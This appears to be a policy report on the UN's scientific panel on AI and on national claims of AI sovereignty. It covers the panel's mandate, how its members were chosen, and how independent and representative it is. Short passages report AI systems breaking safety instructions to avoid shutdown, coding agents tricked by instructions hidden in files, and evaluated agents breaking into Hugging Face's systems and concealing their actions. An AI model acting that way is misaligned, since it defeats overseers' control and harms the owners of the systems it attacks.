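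The third revision of the UN General Assembly draft, dated 24 June, let the panel set up working groups and required the disclosure of conflicts of interest, which had previously only been recommended. It also barred UN employees from membership and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. The fourth revision, dated 17 July, applied the two-member limit to affiliation instead of nationality and no longer mentioned nominations by states.

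The final text restored the nationality limit and state nominations, and kept the affiliation limit. The nationality limit means the 40 members must come from at least 20 countries, so one country can't fill the panel from its universities. The affiliation limit prevents one company from supplying many members from different countries, but nothing caps the total number from industry.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The United States let it pass, although at the same meeting it demanded a vote on an unrelated resolution and cast the only vote against that one.

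The table compares the final text with the requests that the G77 made in February and March.

| | What the G77 asked for | What the Assembly adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | States elect the bureau; experts go through nomination and review; no selection committee | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends 40 people, considering state nominations; the Assembly appoints them |
| Limits by nationality and affiliation | No numerical limit; fair regional balance at every level | At most two members of the same nationality or affiliation |
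| Steering | Plenary of governments, elected bureau, and executive or steering committee | No plenary; panel members elect two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs |
| Reports | Annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports; power to commission studies | One annual report, with briefs when the panel sees fit; existing research only |
| Secretariat | Support from the UN Secretariat and relevant agencies, with details undecided | The Secretary-General arranges support from across the UN within existing resources |
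| Civilian scope | Focus on sustainable development; no explicit limit to civilian AI | Non-military AI only |

The resolution does not include the plenary, state-elected bureau, power to commission research or fellowships that the G77 wanted. The G77 did keep a selection committee out of the text, and one co-chair must come from a developing country. Donors must also make voluntary contributions public, which partly meets the group's request for open funding.

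In its speech on adoption, the G77 said it had shown "considerable flexibility" during eight months of negotiation, in which Kenya represented it. It warned other states not to read this as a compromise on its core priorities, which included participation in nominations and a strong intergovernmental framework. It had compromised on at least the framework, since the Assembly can give the panel its views but cannot approve or change a report.

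### What the resolution left undefined

Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". Without a plenary to write the rules, much of that work fell to the 40 members. The resolution does not settle:

- whether the panel decides by consensus or by majority, and how it reports disagreement
- who reviews a draft, and whether governments may see it before publication
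- which conflicts of interest disqualify a candidate, and who judges them
- how the panel chooses the questions it will study
- whether members may serve a second term, and how to replace one who leaves

Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports or whether the panel sets its own agenda. The resolution does not require governments to approve reports, so they have no formal veto. But the panel could still send them drafts and accept their changes.

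The panel's expected results could also be interpreted in different ways. At a briefing in June 2026, the G77 asked the co-chairs whether the first report would contain concrete recommendations, although almost a year earlier the bloc had accepted a resolution that rules out prescriptive reports (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

The wording on the secretariat was deliberately vague. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for shrinking donor funds and lobby governments to protect their own mandates, so states wanted them to provide only administrative help. The zero draft had named the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to support the panel. The second revision removed the names, and the final text refers instead to a working group of many UN agencies.

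The same three bodies nevertheless reviewed the candidates before the Secretary-General drew up his list, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the 40 places, about 65 for each. The G77 had kept a selection committee out of the resolution, so UN offices did the selecting.

Governments also kept a way to change the panel. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. A single state cannot remove a finding that embarrasses it, but if enough governments are unhappy, they can rewrite or end the mandate before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

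### The vote on the members

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 people on the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Paraguay, Tunisia and Ukraine are middle-income countries, and Paraguay and Tunisia also belong to the G77, which supported the list.

The United States had requested the vote. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. She invoked sovereignty and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle new technology. The Associated Press reported that the United States also objected because it would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments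 might influence, and because it considered the selection of the panel "non-transparent".

The panel cannot make rules or even recommend policies, so the complaint about regulation does not apply to it. The fear of authoritarian influence would have been more justified under the G77's original design, which gave every government a seat in the plenary. Under the adopted text, China and the United States each have two members, and the reports do not need either government's approval.

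The objection to the selection process is stronger. The resolution required the Secretary-General to publish the call and its criteria, but did not require him to explain why he chose one candidate over another. The Assembly then voted on the list as a whole.

Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, supported the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The G77 praised the Secretary-General's efforts to recommend experts from many regions and said developing countries needed impartial scientific guidance to design their own policies. Mexico also regretted the vote and welcomed the balance of disciplines, regions and levels of technological development among the members. China asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue.

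The European Union and several other states called on the panel's expert members to protect its independence. The United Kingdom urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, which would fill gaps that the governments had left in the resolution.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The resolution allows states to nominate candidates and requires them to disclose their interests, but it gives no test for when a candidate's link to a government is too close. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov alone. The UN's account gives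 no reason for the votes of Paraguay and Tunisia.

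## How independent and representative the UN panel is

The resolution left the panel to work out most of its own procedures, so its conduct since February 2026 is better evidence of its independence than its mandate is. Its membership shows to what extent the countries that asked for a panel got experts who know their circumstances.

### Members, staff and money

People from more than 140 countries applied during an open call between 25 September and 31 October 2025, according to the UN panel's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General picked his 40 candidates for their expertise in AI, and also considered their discipline, region, gender and country's level of development. The members are 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Most are computer scientists, but the panel also includes two physicists, a physician, a philosopher and a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

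At their first meeting, the members elected Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chair alongside Bengio. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. She holds the co-chair post that the resolution reserves for someone from a developing country.

The members met in person for three days in Madrid in April 2026 and held more than 60 online meetings before July. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the report's launch, Ressa said they had written the report in about a month and a half, with figures up to May.

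The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat. Nine people from five other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office, served as rapporteurs. Three staff of the United Nations University helped draft and edit the report.

The UN's regular budget did not cover all of this work, and no middle-income government is among the four donors the secretariat thanks in the report. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities".

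### What the panel reported in July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has findings in seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, technical systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

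The panel's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It notes that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. It also reports that AI systems in laboratory tests broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in files the agents read. These figures measure different things, and the 84 per cent is only the worst result, so the claim about pace is the panel's judgement of the evidence rather than a comparison of two measured rates. The judgement is still reasonable, since the panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

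The panel's second concern is that developers largely assess their own products. Leading companies have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but each company sets its own and no outsider verifies them. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers face independent assessment, and the panel writes that without something similar for AI, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

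Most countries are far from the AI frontier. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent and all other countries together had 10 per cent. The supply chain is even more concentrated, with a single company holding at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them.

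The United Nations report treats the "AI divide" as a gap in countries' capacity to influence AI as well as in their access to it. That capacity consists of infrastructure, trained people, and a government that can understand and regulate the technology. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may gain access but lose practical control over standards, safeguards and how well the systems suit local needs. Open-weight models reduce this risk because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot withdraw the model. But users can remove the safeguards from such models, and the developer cannot see how they use them.

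The poor fit can be dangerous. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which between 7 and 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis.

The panel also cannot yet say with confidence whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy, how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, or which governance measures work. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument, but few include any measurement of their effects.

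### Independence from governments

The panel has strong formal protection from governments. Its members work as UN "experts on mission" and have each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The panel had full discretion over what went into the July report. The UN says it does not review or approve the panel's findings, which partly answers the question Tucker and colleagues raised about filtering by states.

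Some members nevertheless have close links to a government. The UN panel's *Panel Members* page lists Yutaka Matsuo as chair of the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Andrei Neznamov, whose appointment Ukraine objected to, chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. These members know what governments need from an assessment, but their governments still employ them or appoint them to committees, even though they promise to take no instructions.

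The donors include the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the panel has two German members, one Japanese and one Spanish. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report does not state the amounts or conditions of the donations, or separate money from help in kind. They do not claim that the donors influenced the findings, but they suggest that governments pay into a common pool so that no donor's money is tied to a particular piece of work.

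The report is also cautious about naming governments. It names the United States and China as the countries with most of the computing power, which neither disputes. But it cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to those with tighter media control, without naming any of the countries. Its passage on elections describes robocalls that used the cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" without saying which one. Ressa told journalists that the report is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it does not prescribe policy. Leaving out names would also help make it usable there. There is no evidence that any government asked for names to be left out, but the panel has not yet shown that it would publish a finding that seriously embarrassed a large state.

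Governments may also gain a say in what the panel studies. The panel writes that it will take the results of the Global Dialogue into account and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This resembles the first step in the climate panel's procedure, where governments help define the questions. It gives them no control over the answers, so it seems a fair way to make the work more useful to them. However, requests from 193 states could crowd out subjects that no government wants studied.

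### Independence from industry

Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms, as Tony Oweke pointed out in a June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations essay. They are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. None of them is American, so the panel lists them under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy.

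Oweke's count leaves out smaller and non-American companies. Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, Román Orús is chief scientific officer of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, Awa Bousso Dramé runs CoastGIS, and Tuka Alhanai is a partner in an AI services firm. Including them, at least eight members, or one in five, currently hold a position in a company. The press release for the July report, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), describes all the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". They may do the panel's work independently, but some clearly work for employers with a stake in its findings.

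CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* reports that several civil society organisations asked the UN to exclude industry-backed candidates from the panel and consult companies separately. This would have removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it would also have excluded Girmaw, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya and is one of the few members who work in Africa. A ban on company staff would also not have covered university researchers who depend on company grants, and industry funds much AI research.

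Published declarations of interest would help with both groups. Candidates had to disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the July report or the documents about the panel's organisation. They compare this with the practice of three other bodies:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports.
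- The climate panel keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Full publication is also possible for an AI panel. The European Commission publishes the declarations and biographies of the experts on the scientific panel that advises it on AI.

A passage on open models shows why readers might want the same from the UN panel. Its examples from many regions include Meta's Llama and GigaChat, from Sberbank's technology arm. Panel members work for both companies. The mentions are brief and appear beside competitors' models, so they aren't evidence of bias. But the report does not state who wrote each passage or whether anyone stepped aside, so readers cannot check.

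Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves and then relies on evidence from developers or groups close to them. This is partly right. To describe how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found old flaws in widely used software, the panel relies largely on publications by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which used the model to repair its Firefox browser. For broader capability trends, however, it mostly cites Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations outside the companies. The panel has few other sources, but it could still mark which results come only from the developer.

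The panel has been willing to criticise a leading company. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions.

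That concern applies to the whole industry, including panel members' employers, but the incident itself involved a company that employs no panel member. A brief about a failure at Google or Meta would be a harder test of the panel's independence.

### Independence from the UN

Governments did not want to give the panel's secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to Oweke. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, and its staff also handle the panel's fundraising and communications.

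The panel's independence has some safeguards. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The three drafters from the United Nations University answer to the panel on the content of its texts and to the university only on administrative matters. Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation, because the office has its own policy mandate.

The July report gives some grounds for this worry, because it favours the UN in three places. The panel starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale". It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. It also suggests that Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI may help countries pay for computing power and skills.

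These are opinions about institutions, and the last two come close to the policy advice that the mandate rules out. The panel describes the alternatives to a UN platform, such as the AI summits and the network of safety institutes, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", but cites no research on whether a UN forum would do better. The members may well have reached this view on their own, since they accepted seats on a UN body. But a government that prefers another forum has a reason to discount these passages, and the panel would lose little by leaving them out.

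### How the panel handles disagreement

The panel has a mandate to document disagreement among scientists as well as consensus. In the July report, the members declare "a broad consensus" and add that nobody has to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa called the result "the minimum we all agree on". These descriptions can't both be strictly true, because a report that can include points some members reject is not limited to what they all accept.

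Tucker and colleagues' complaint that the panel smoothed over its disagreements is unfair to its coverage of the economy. The panel reports forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates nearly all work, and explains why they differ. But these are disagreements between published studies. The report does not show where the panel's own 40 members were divided, how many held each view, or how they settled their differences.

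Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the members built "toward the center". Some members may therefore think the dangers are greater than the report suggests, and others may think it gives too much weight to frontier risks. A ministry deciding how much to spend on each problem would want to know whether they do, but that information is missing. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the panel publish its rules for reaching conclusions, present minority views, and state how confident it is in each finding.

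They also argue that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers existing harms and inequality in much less depth, in line with the research interests of prominent members. The report's contents only partly support this, since it has long passages on languages, children's rights, discrimination, health care and disinformation. The criticism applies better to the headline warning and the choice of subject for the first brief. In July the panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects, but it then wrote about loss of control. A serious incident in the meantime was a good reason to change plans. A published method for choosing subjects would let outsiders judge such decisions.

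### Who holds the seats

The table sorts the panel's members by the income class of their country of nationality and of the country where they work. It counts seats, which are easier to count than influence. The nationalities and jobs come from the panel's list of members, and the income classes are the latest the World Bank had published when the Assembly appointed the members.

| Income class | Members by nationality | Members by workplace |
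|---|---|---|
| High | 23 | 27 |
| Middle | 14 | 6 |
| Low | 3 | 1 |
| Both high and middle | 0 | 1 |
| Location not stated | 0 | 5 |

Seventeen of the panel's 40 members are nationals of low- or middle-income countries. The *International AI Safety Report* has a much narrower group of writers, almost all of whom work in North America or Europe. Low- and middle-income countries' share of the panel is still smaller than their share of the world's population. Two of the 14 members from middle-income countries are Chinese. Nationals of the G77 and China, including rich members such as Singapore and Chile, hold 19 seats, just under half, although the bloc has two-thirds of the votes in the Assembly.

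The panel leans further towards rich countries when members are counted by where they work. Six members clearly work in middle-income countries (Brazil, China, India, Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye). Even if the five without a stated location did too, the total would be only 11. Ressa is the one member in both income groups, because she has posts at Rappler in Manila and at Columbia University in New York.

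Africa has eight members by nationality, but only three of them work on the continent, according to the list: Girmaw in Kenya, Vukosi Marivate in South Africa and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda. Others teach in Switzerland, Luxembourg, Canada and the United States. The United States has two members by nationality, the most the resolution allows, but seven members work there, not counting Ressa. Because the limit applies only to nationality, it does not restrict how many members share the same universities, funders and national debates.

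Workplace is also an imperfect measure. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Researchers abroad often keep such ties, and some left because their home universities lacked the computers they needed for their work. But a member who works in Dakar or Lima is more likely to know which local clinics have electricity and which official would have to enforce a rule.

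When the Assembly appointed the panel, Iran said the "voice of developing countries must be heard", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The member from Iran, Hoda Heidari, works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Like all the members, she serves in a personal capacity and does not represent Iran or its region.

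### Whether the seats bring influence

A member has influence if the report would have been different without them. Outsiders can look for signs of that influence in the choice of subjects, evidence and wording.

The panel's choice of subjects is the most encouraging sign. It covers African languages, mobile-money scams, smallholder farming, and health tools in Rwanda and Kenya. Several members have worked on such problems. Marivate, for example, co-founded Masakhane, a network that builds language technology for Africa. These members may well have put the subjects on the agenda, but the panel's mandate is broad, so it might have covered many of the same subjects with fewer members from the Global South.

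Much of the research the panel draws on comes from rich countries, and the panel warns that economic policy based on it may not work "where two thirds of the world's workers live". Even if all 40 members had an equal say, their sources would still be mostly about rich countries.

Outsiders can learn least about who shaped the wording, because the panel does not publish who drafted each passage or who attended its meetings. It held over 60 online meetings in about three months, or roughly five a week. A professor with research assistants and a light teaching load could take part in more of them than a lecturer with neither. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish attendance records and meeting summaries, which would show whether members from poorer countries contributed less.

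Member states had a chance to influence the report in June 2026, when the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on their plans. The G77 had asked about concrete recommendations, and Bengio answered at the launch that these would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence.

The United Arab Emirates, a high-income member of the G77, endorsed the bloc's statement and raised more specific points. The UAE Mission to the UN asked whether the report would cover people with disabilities, the use of AI in humanitarian work, and AI's demand for energy and water. The published text deals with these unevenly:

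- **Disability:** the panel mentions assistive technology in passing but has no findings on inclusion.
- **Humanitarian work:** a passage describes early-warning systems that trigger cash payments before a food crisis, with evidence from 12 countries.
- **Energy and water:** the panel reports growing consumption and a lack of standard measurements. It does not assess water recycling or renewable power for data centres, which the Emirates had asked about.

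Where the report does match the request, the request probably did not cause the match, because the members had collected figures only up to May and published on 1 July. The next annual report will go to the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. By then the panel will have had almost a year to respond to governments' requests, and outsiders will be able to compare what richer and poorer states asked for with what the panel chose to study.

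## What governments mean by sovereignty over AI

In February 2026 the United States invoked sovereignty when it voted against the UN panel's members. At the same meeting, the G77 supported the members and asked for international AI frameworks that uphold national sovereignty. Both sides could invoke sovereignty because governments use the word to make several different claims.

### Four claims behind one word

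A government that speaks of AI sovereignty may be claiming any of these:

- **The right to regulate:** the state makes its own laws on AI, and no other state or organisation can overrule them.
- **Control of data:** the state decides where data about its people and institutions stays, who may use it and on what terms.
- **Ownership:** the state, or its own companies and universities, own the computers and models that the country relies on.
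- **The ability to judge:** people in the country can test an AI system and decide for themselves whether it is safe and useful.

Every state has the right to regulate AI, but some may be able to do little with it. Chinese and Japanese firms supply most of Cambodia's AI market, and suppliers determine how data flows and which technical standards apply. As a result, Cambodian regulators can enforce little, according to *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai. In Mexico, the obstacle is domestic. Senators have introduced more than 60 bills on AI since 2018, but none has become a dedicated AI law.

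A state can keep control of data without owning the technology. *No Euro tone again* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that US officials at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi offered other countries American AI systems that would keep sensitive data inside the buyer's borders.

A government's ability to evaluate AI systems is also separate from its ownership of chips or models. It can buy large numbers of chips without hiring anyone who knows how to test a model. Singapore, by contrast, does not produce frontier models, but its government developed AI Verify, a testing framework that other Southeast Asian countries can use.

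A country can own some parts of its AI infrastructure but not others. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has about 57 data centres but still depends on foreign partners for its most important chips and for the large models that run on them.

### Three hard cases

Turkcell, a Turkish telecoms company, has a $3 billion agreement with Google Cloud for a large group of data centres that should open in 2028 or 2029. The host government can tax and inspect such a site, whoever owns it, and require it to keep certain data in the country. If the operator is American, US courts can also order it to hand over data it controls abroad, under the CLOUD Act of 2018. A customer who alone holds the encryption keys can prevent this for stored data, but an AI model normally needs the data decrypted to work on it. The host government could also seize the building, but it would then have the chips without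 the company's software and engineers.

A country can build a national model by adapting a foreign one. Meta in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France have all published open-weight models. A ministry or university can download one, train it further on local texts and run it on its own computers. It then controls how that copy is used, and neither the developer nor the developer's government can switch it off. Testers can also examine the model more closely than one they reach only through a company's website. But the developer chose most of the training data, so political slants and hidden faults may survive the adaptation. The country also depends on the developer for the next version.

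**A model owned jointly by a region.** Adji Bousso Dieng, a Senegalese member of the UN panel who works at Princeton University, told RFI that a pan-African AI was one of her goals. She wanted practical cooperation on education, training and trade instead of "political slogans about sovereignty". A shared model would spread the cost, but its owners would have to agree which country houses the computers, whose law covers the data and what happens when a member leaves. A small state might have little more control over a neighbour's data centre than over an American one, but it could have a vote on how the model is run, which a commercial supplier would be unlikely to offer.

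| | Right to regulate | Control of data | Ownership | Ability to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-owned data centre | Kept | Partial, since foreign courts may also reach the data | None | Unchanged |
| Adapted open-weight model on local computers | Kept | Kept | A copy, without a claim to later versions | Better, if the country has testers |
| Regional model | Kept, but members must coordinate | Depends on the host country and the agreement | A share | Pooled among members |

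### What governments and blocs have claimed

**India** puts most of its AI money into ownership. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that funds computing power, datasets, Indian models, training, start-ups and safety work. The programme has deployed more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. But India wants to govern AI with other countries. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for collective efforts on governance and standards, as well as for technology "rooted in local ecosystems" (Uribe Terán, 2025, *The AI Race*).

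A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit, whose declaration calls for more international cooperation that respects national sovereignty. ThePrint lists the United States, China, Russia and Brazil among the signatories. These governments disagree on most other questions of AI governance, so each probably interprets "national sovereignty" in its own way. Signing also committed them to little, because the declaration's principles are voluntary (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 2026).

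**Brazil** has concentrated on the right to regulate. Its Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house in March 2025. The government also has an AI plan for 2024 to 2028, worth about 23 billion reais, which funds public services and high-performance computers. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was worried about private power as well as foreign governments. He said at the 2025 BRICS summit that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

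Okolo and Raji describe the **African Union's** continental strategy of July 2024 as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding regional instrument. The strategy groups risks by kind, whereas the EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose. Its four groups are risks to the environment, risks from faults such as bias, risks to jobs and equality, and risks to African values. They include the loss of indigenous knowledge and data centres that threaten water supplies. The African Union is claiming the right to decide what counts as harm, which is part of the ability to judge AI systems, but the strategy gives less detail on who would test them.

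**Malaysia** treats sovereignty largely as freedom to choose among foreign rules and suppliers. In its action plan for 2026 to 2030, the government draws on the EU's AI Act, the OECD's principles and Singapore's AI Verify, but also promises AI "Made by Malaysia". By 2025 the country's digital agency had secured approval for about $22 billion of digital investment, mainly in AI and data centres. Cai and Guan point out that the plan's results are still unproven.

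In February 2026, the G77 asked for "technological autonomy" and respect for national sovereignty, along with affordable finance, technology transfer and "comprehensive international frameworks" for AI. The bloc evidently sees no conflict between sovereignty and international rules, though it did not specify whether those rules should be binding.

**BRICS** leaders made the fullest statement, in July 2025. It covers only non-military AI and touches on all four claims. The leaders supported every country's right to "establish their own regulatory frameworks within their jurisdictions", to protect its data and to build its own research and infrastructure. They also favoured open-source development so that researchers could audit AI systems. They warned that if a few actors controlled artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work), other countries could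 become dependent in new ways.

The leaders also wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and said that countries must avoid fragmented rules "at all costs". That is hard to combine with a separate framework for each country. To reconcile the two, they called for compatible technical standards, agreed by consensus and written so that they do not shut smaller companies and developing economies out of markets. Indonesia had joined BRICS by then, so the statement commits it too. Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam were only partner countries, according to BRICS (2025).

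At the September 2026 summit in New Delhi, the leaders promised to carry out the 2025 statement and to cooperate towards a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) reports that they also noted a proposal for a shared collection of digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, and backed a feasibility study for a communications network between members.

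An ecosystem that BRICS owns collectively would not make each member self-reliant. Ethiopia or Brazil could end up buying more from China, the only member with frontier developers. A second supplier would still improve their position, as long as they could keep using the first.

### Fudan University's four types

Cai and Guan try to explain why developing countries make such different claims. They sort countries by capability (what a state can do with AI) and orientation (what it wants from AI governance). The table adds ranks from the *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* for the countries they discuss. The index covers 195 governments and is one of their measures of capability.

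| Type | Capability | Main aim | Examples | Readiness ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Use AI for farming, health, schools and public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal | 68 to 96 |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Keep flexibility through voluntary regional rules | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Viet Nam, Philippines | 7 to 46 |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Write their own rules and build their own infrastructure | India, Brazil, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Egypt, Mexico, South Africa | 15 to 77 |
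| External-embedding | Weak | Adopt rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Costa Rica, Uruguay, Fiji, Cambodia | 55 to 118 |

The ranks do not match the capability levels. All six rule-balancing countries rank above Egypt, Türkiye, South Africa and Mexico, which supposedly have more capability. Mexico, at 77th, is behind Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda as well. A ranking of governments' readiness does not measure the size of a country's market or its influence in the G20, which may be why Cai and Guan placed Mexico higher. But Mexico's stalled bills are poor evidence that it is shaping its own rules. South Africa published a draft AI policy in April 2026 and quickly withdrew it because it contained references that an AI system had invented.

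Cai and Guan, by contrast, place Uruguay among the countries that mostly adopt others' rules, but it ranks 55th, above South Africa and Mexico. As the G77's chair, it also delivered the bloc's call for technological autonomy. Cai and Guan themselves treat Uruguay and Costa Rica as borderline cases.

Five of Cai and Guan's examples are high-income countries: Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Uruguay and Costa Rica. They acknowledge that Singapore and the two Gulf states are unusual members of the Global South. They also split the sovereignty-shaping type in two, because India and Brazil mainly want to influence rules and agendas, while the Gulf states want computing power and industrial control. This split is more useful than the single type because it separates the right to regulate from ownership. Cai and Guan leave China out of the four types and treat it, like the United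 States and the EU, as a power whose rules and technology other countries must respond to.

The classification is most useful as a description of policies around 2025. Cai and Guan cover only about 22 countries and regions, say that their capability levels are partly estimates, and expect countries to move between types. A negotiator would learn more about how Indonesia will vote on a particular text from its recent statements than from the classification.

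### The American version of sovereignty

The Trump administration invokes sovereignty to oppose UN governance of AI and promote American products. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). He said that no country could be fully self-sufficient in AI, so other countries should buy from the United States through its AI export programme.

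Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, introduced the term "innovation sovereignty" in June 2026. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he meant the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs instead of rebuilding existing technology. Few developing countries could claim that kind of sovereignty soon.

The American definition includes the right to regulate and lets buyers keep their data at home, but it gives them little protection if the supplier changes its terms. Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that Kratsios praised President Trump for repealing the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which he said had restricted AI exports and put India in a "second tier". An Indian official could conclude from this episode that Washington may tighten the terms again under another president.

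China, the other main supplier, does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). This position doesn't make its customers less dependent on Chinese companies.

### Whether sovereignty rules out binding international rules

In September 2026 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quotes him as warning that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". Together with his Delhi speech, this amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

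1. A sovereign state makes the laws for its own people.
2. People's needs differ between countries, so rules on AI must be local.
3. A binding international rule replaces the state's judgement with that of outsiders.
4. A state therefore cannot accept such a rule and remain fully sovereign.

Hardly any government disputes the first premise, and BRICS leaders affirmed it in 2025. Many uses of AI do need local rules. Peru, for example, should decide how its schools use teaching software. But if criminals use a foreign company's model to attack Peruvian hospitals, Peru can punish only the criminals it catches. It can't order the company to change the model unless the company does business in Peru or its home government cooperates.

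The premise about outsiders is the weakest, because a treaty normally binds only the states that agree to it. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923, in a dispute over ships in Germany's Kiel Canal, that a state that limits its own freedom by treaty is using its sovereignty, not abandoning it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which countries outside Europe may also join, binds only those that ratify it.

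A government can consent to international rules and still have little say in them. If it badly needs chips, it may sign a text it had no part in drafting. An organisation that makes new rules by majority vote can also bind a member to something it opposed. These are good reasons for a middle-income country to insist on a seat in the negotiations, a right to withdraw and limits on majority voting, but they do not show that it should refuse every binding rule.

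Supporters of international rules also reply that states lose more sovereignty by depending on foreign suppliers than by signing treaties. A supplier can raise its prices, weaken a model's safeguards or end the service, and the supplier's government can restrict exports. A state that buys AI has no say in these decisions, but it can negotiate a treaty before joining. The UN panel similarly warned in July that countries relying on foreign models and clouds may lose practical control.

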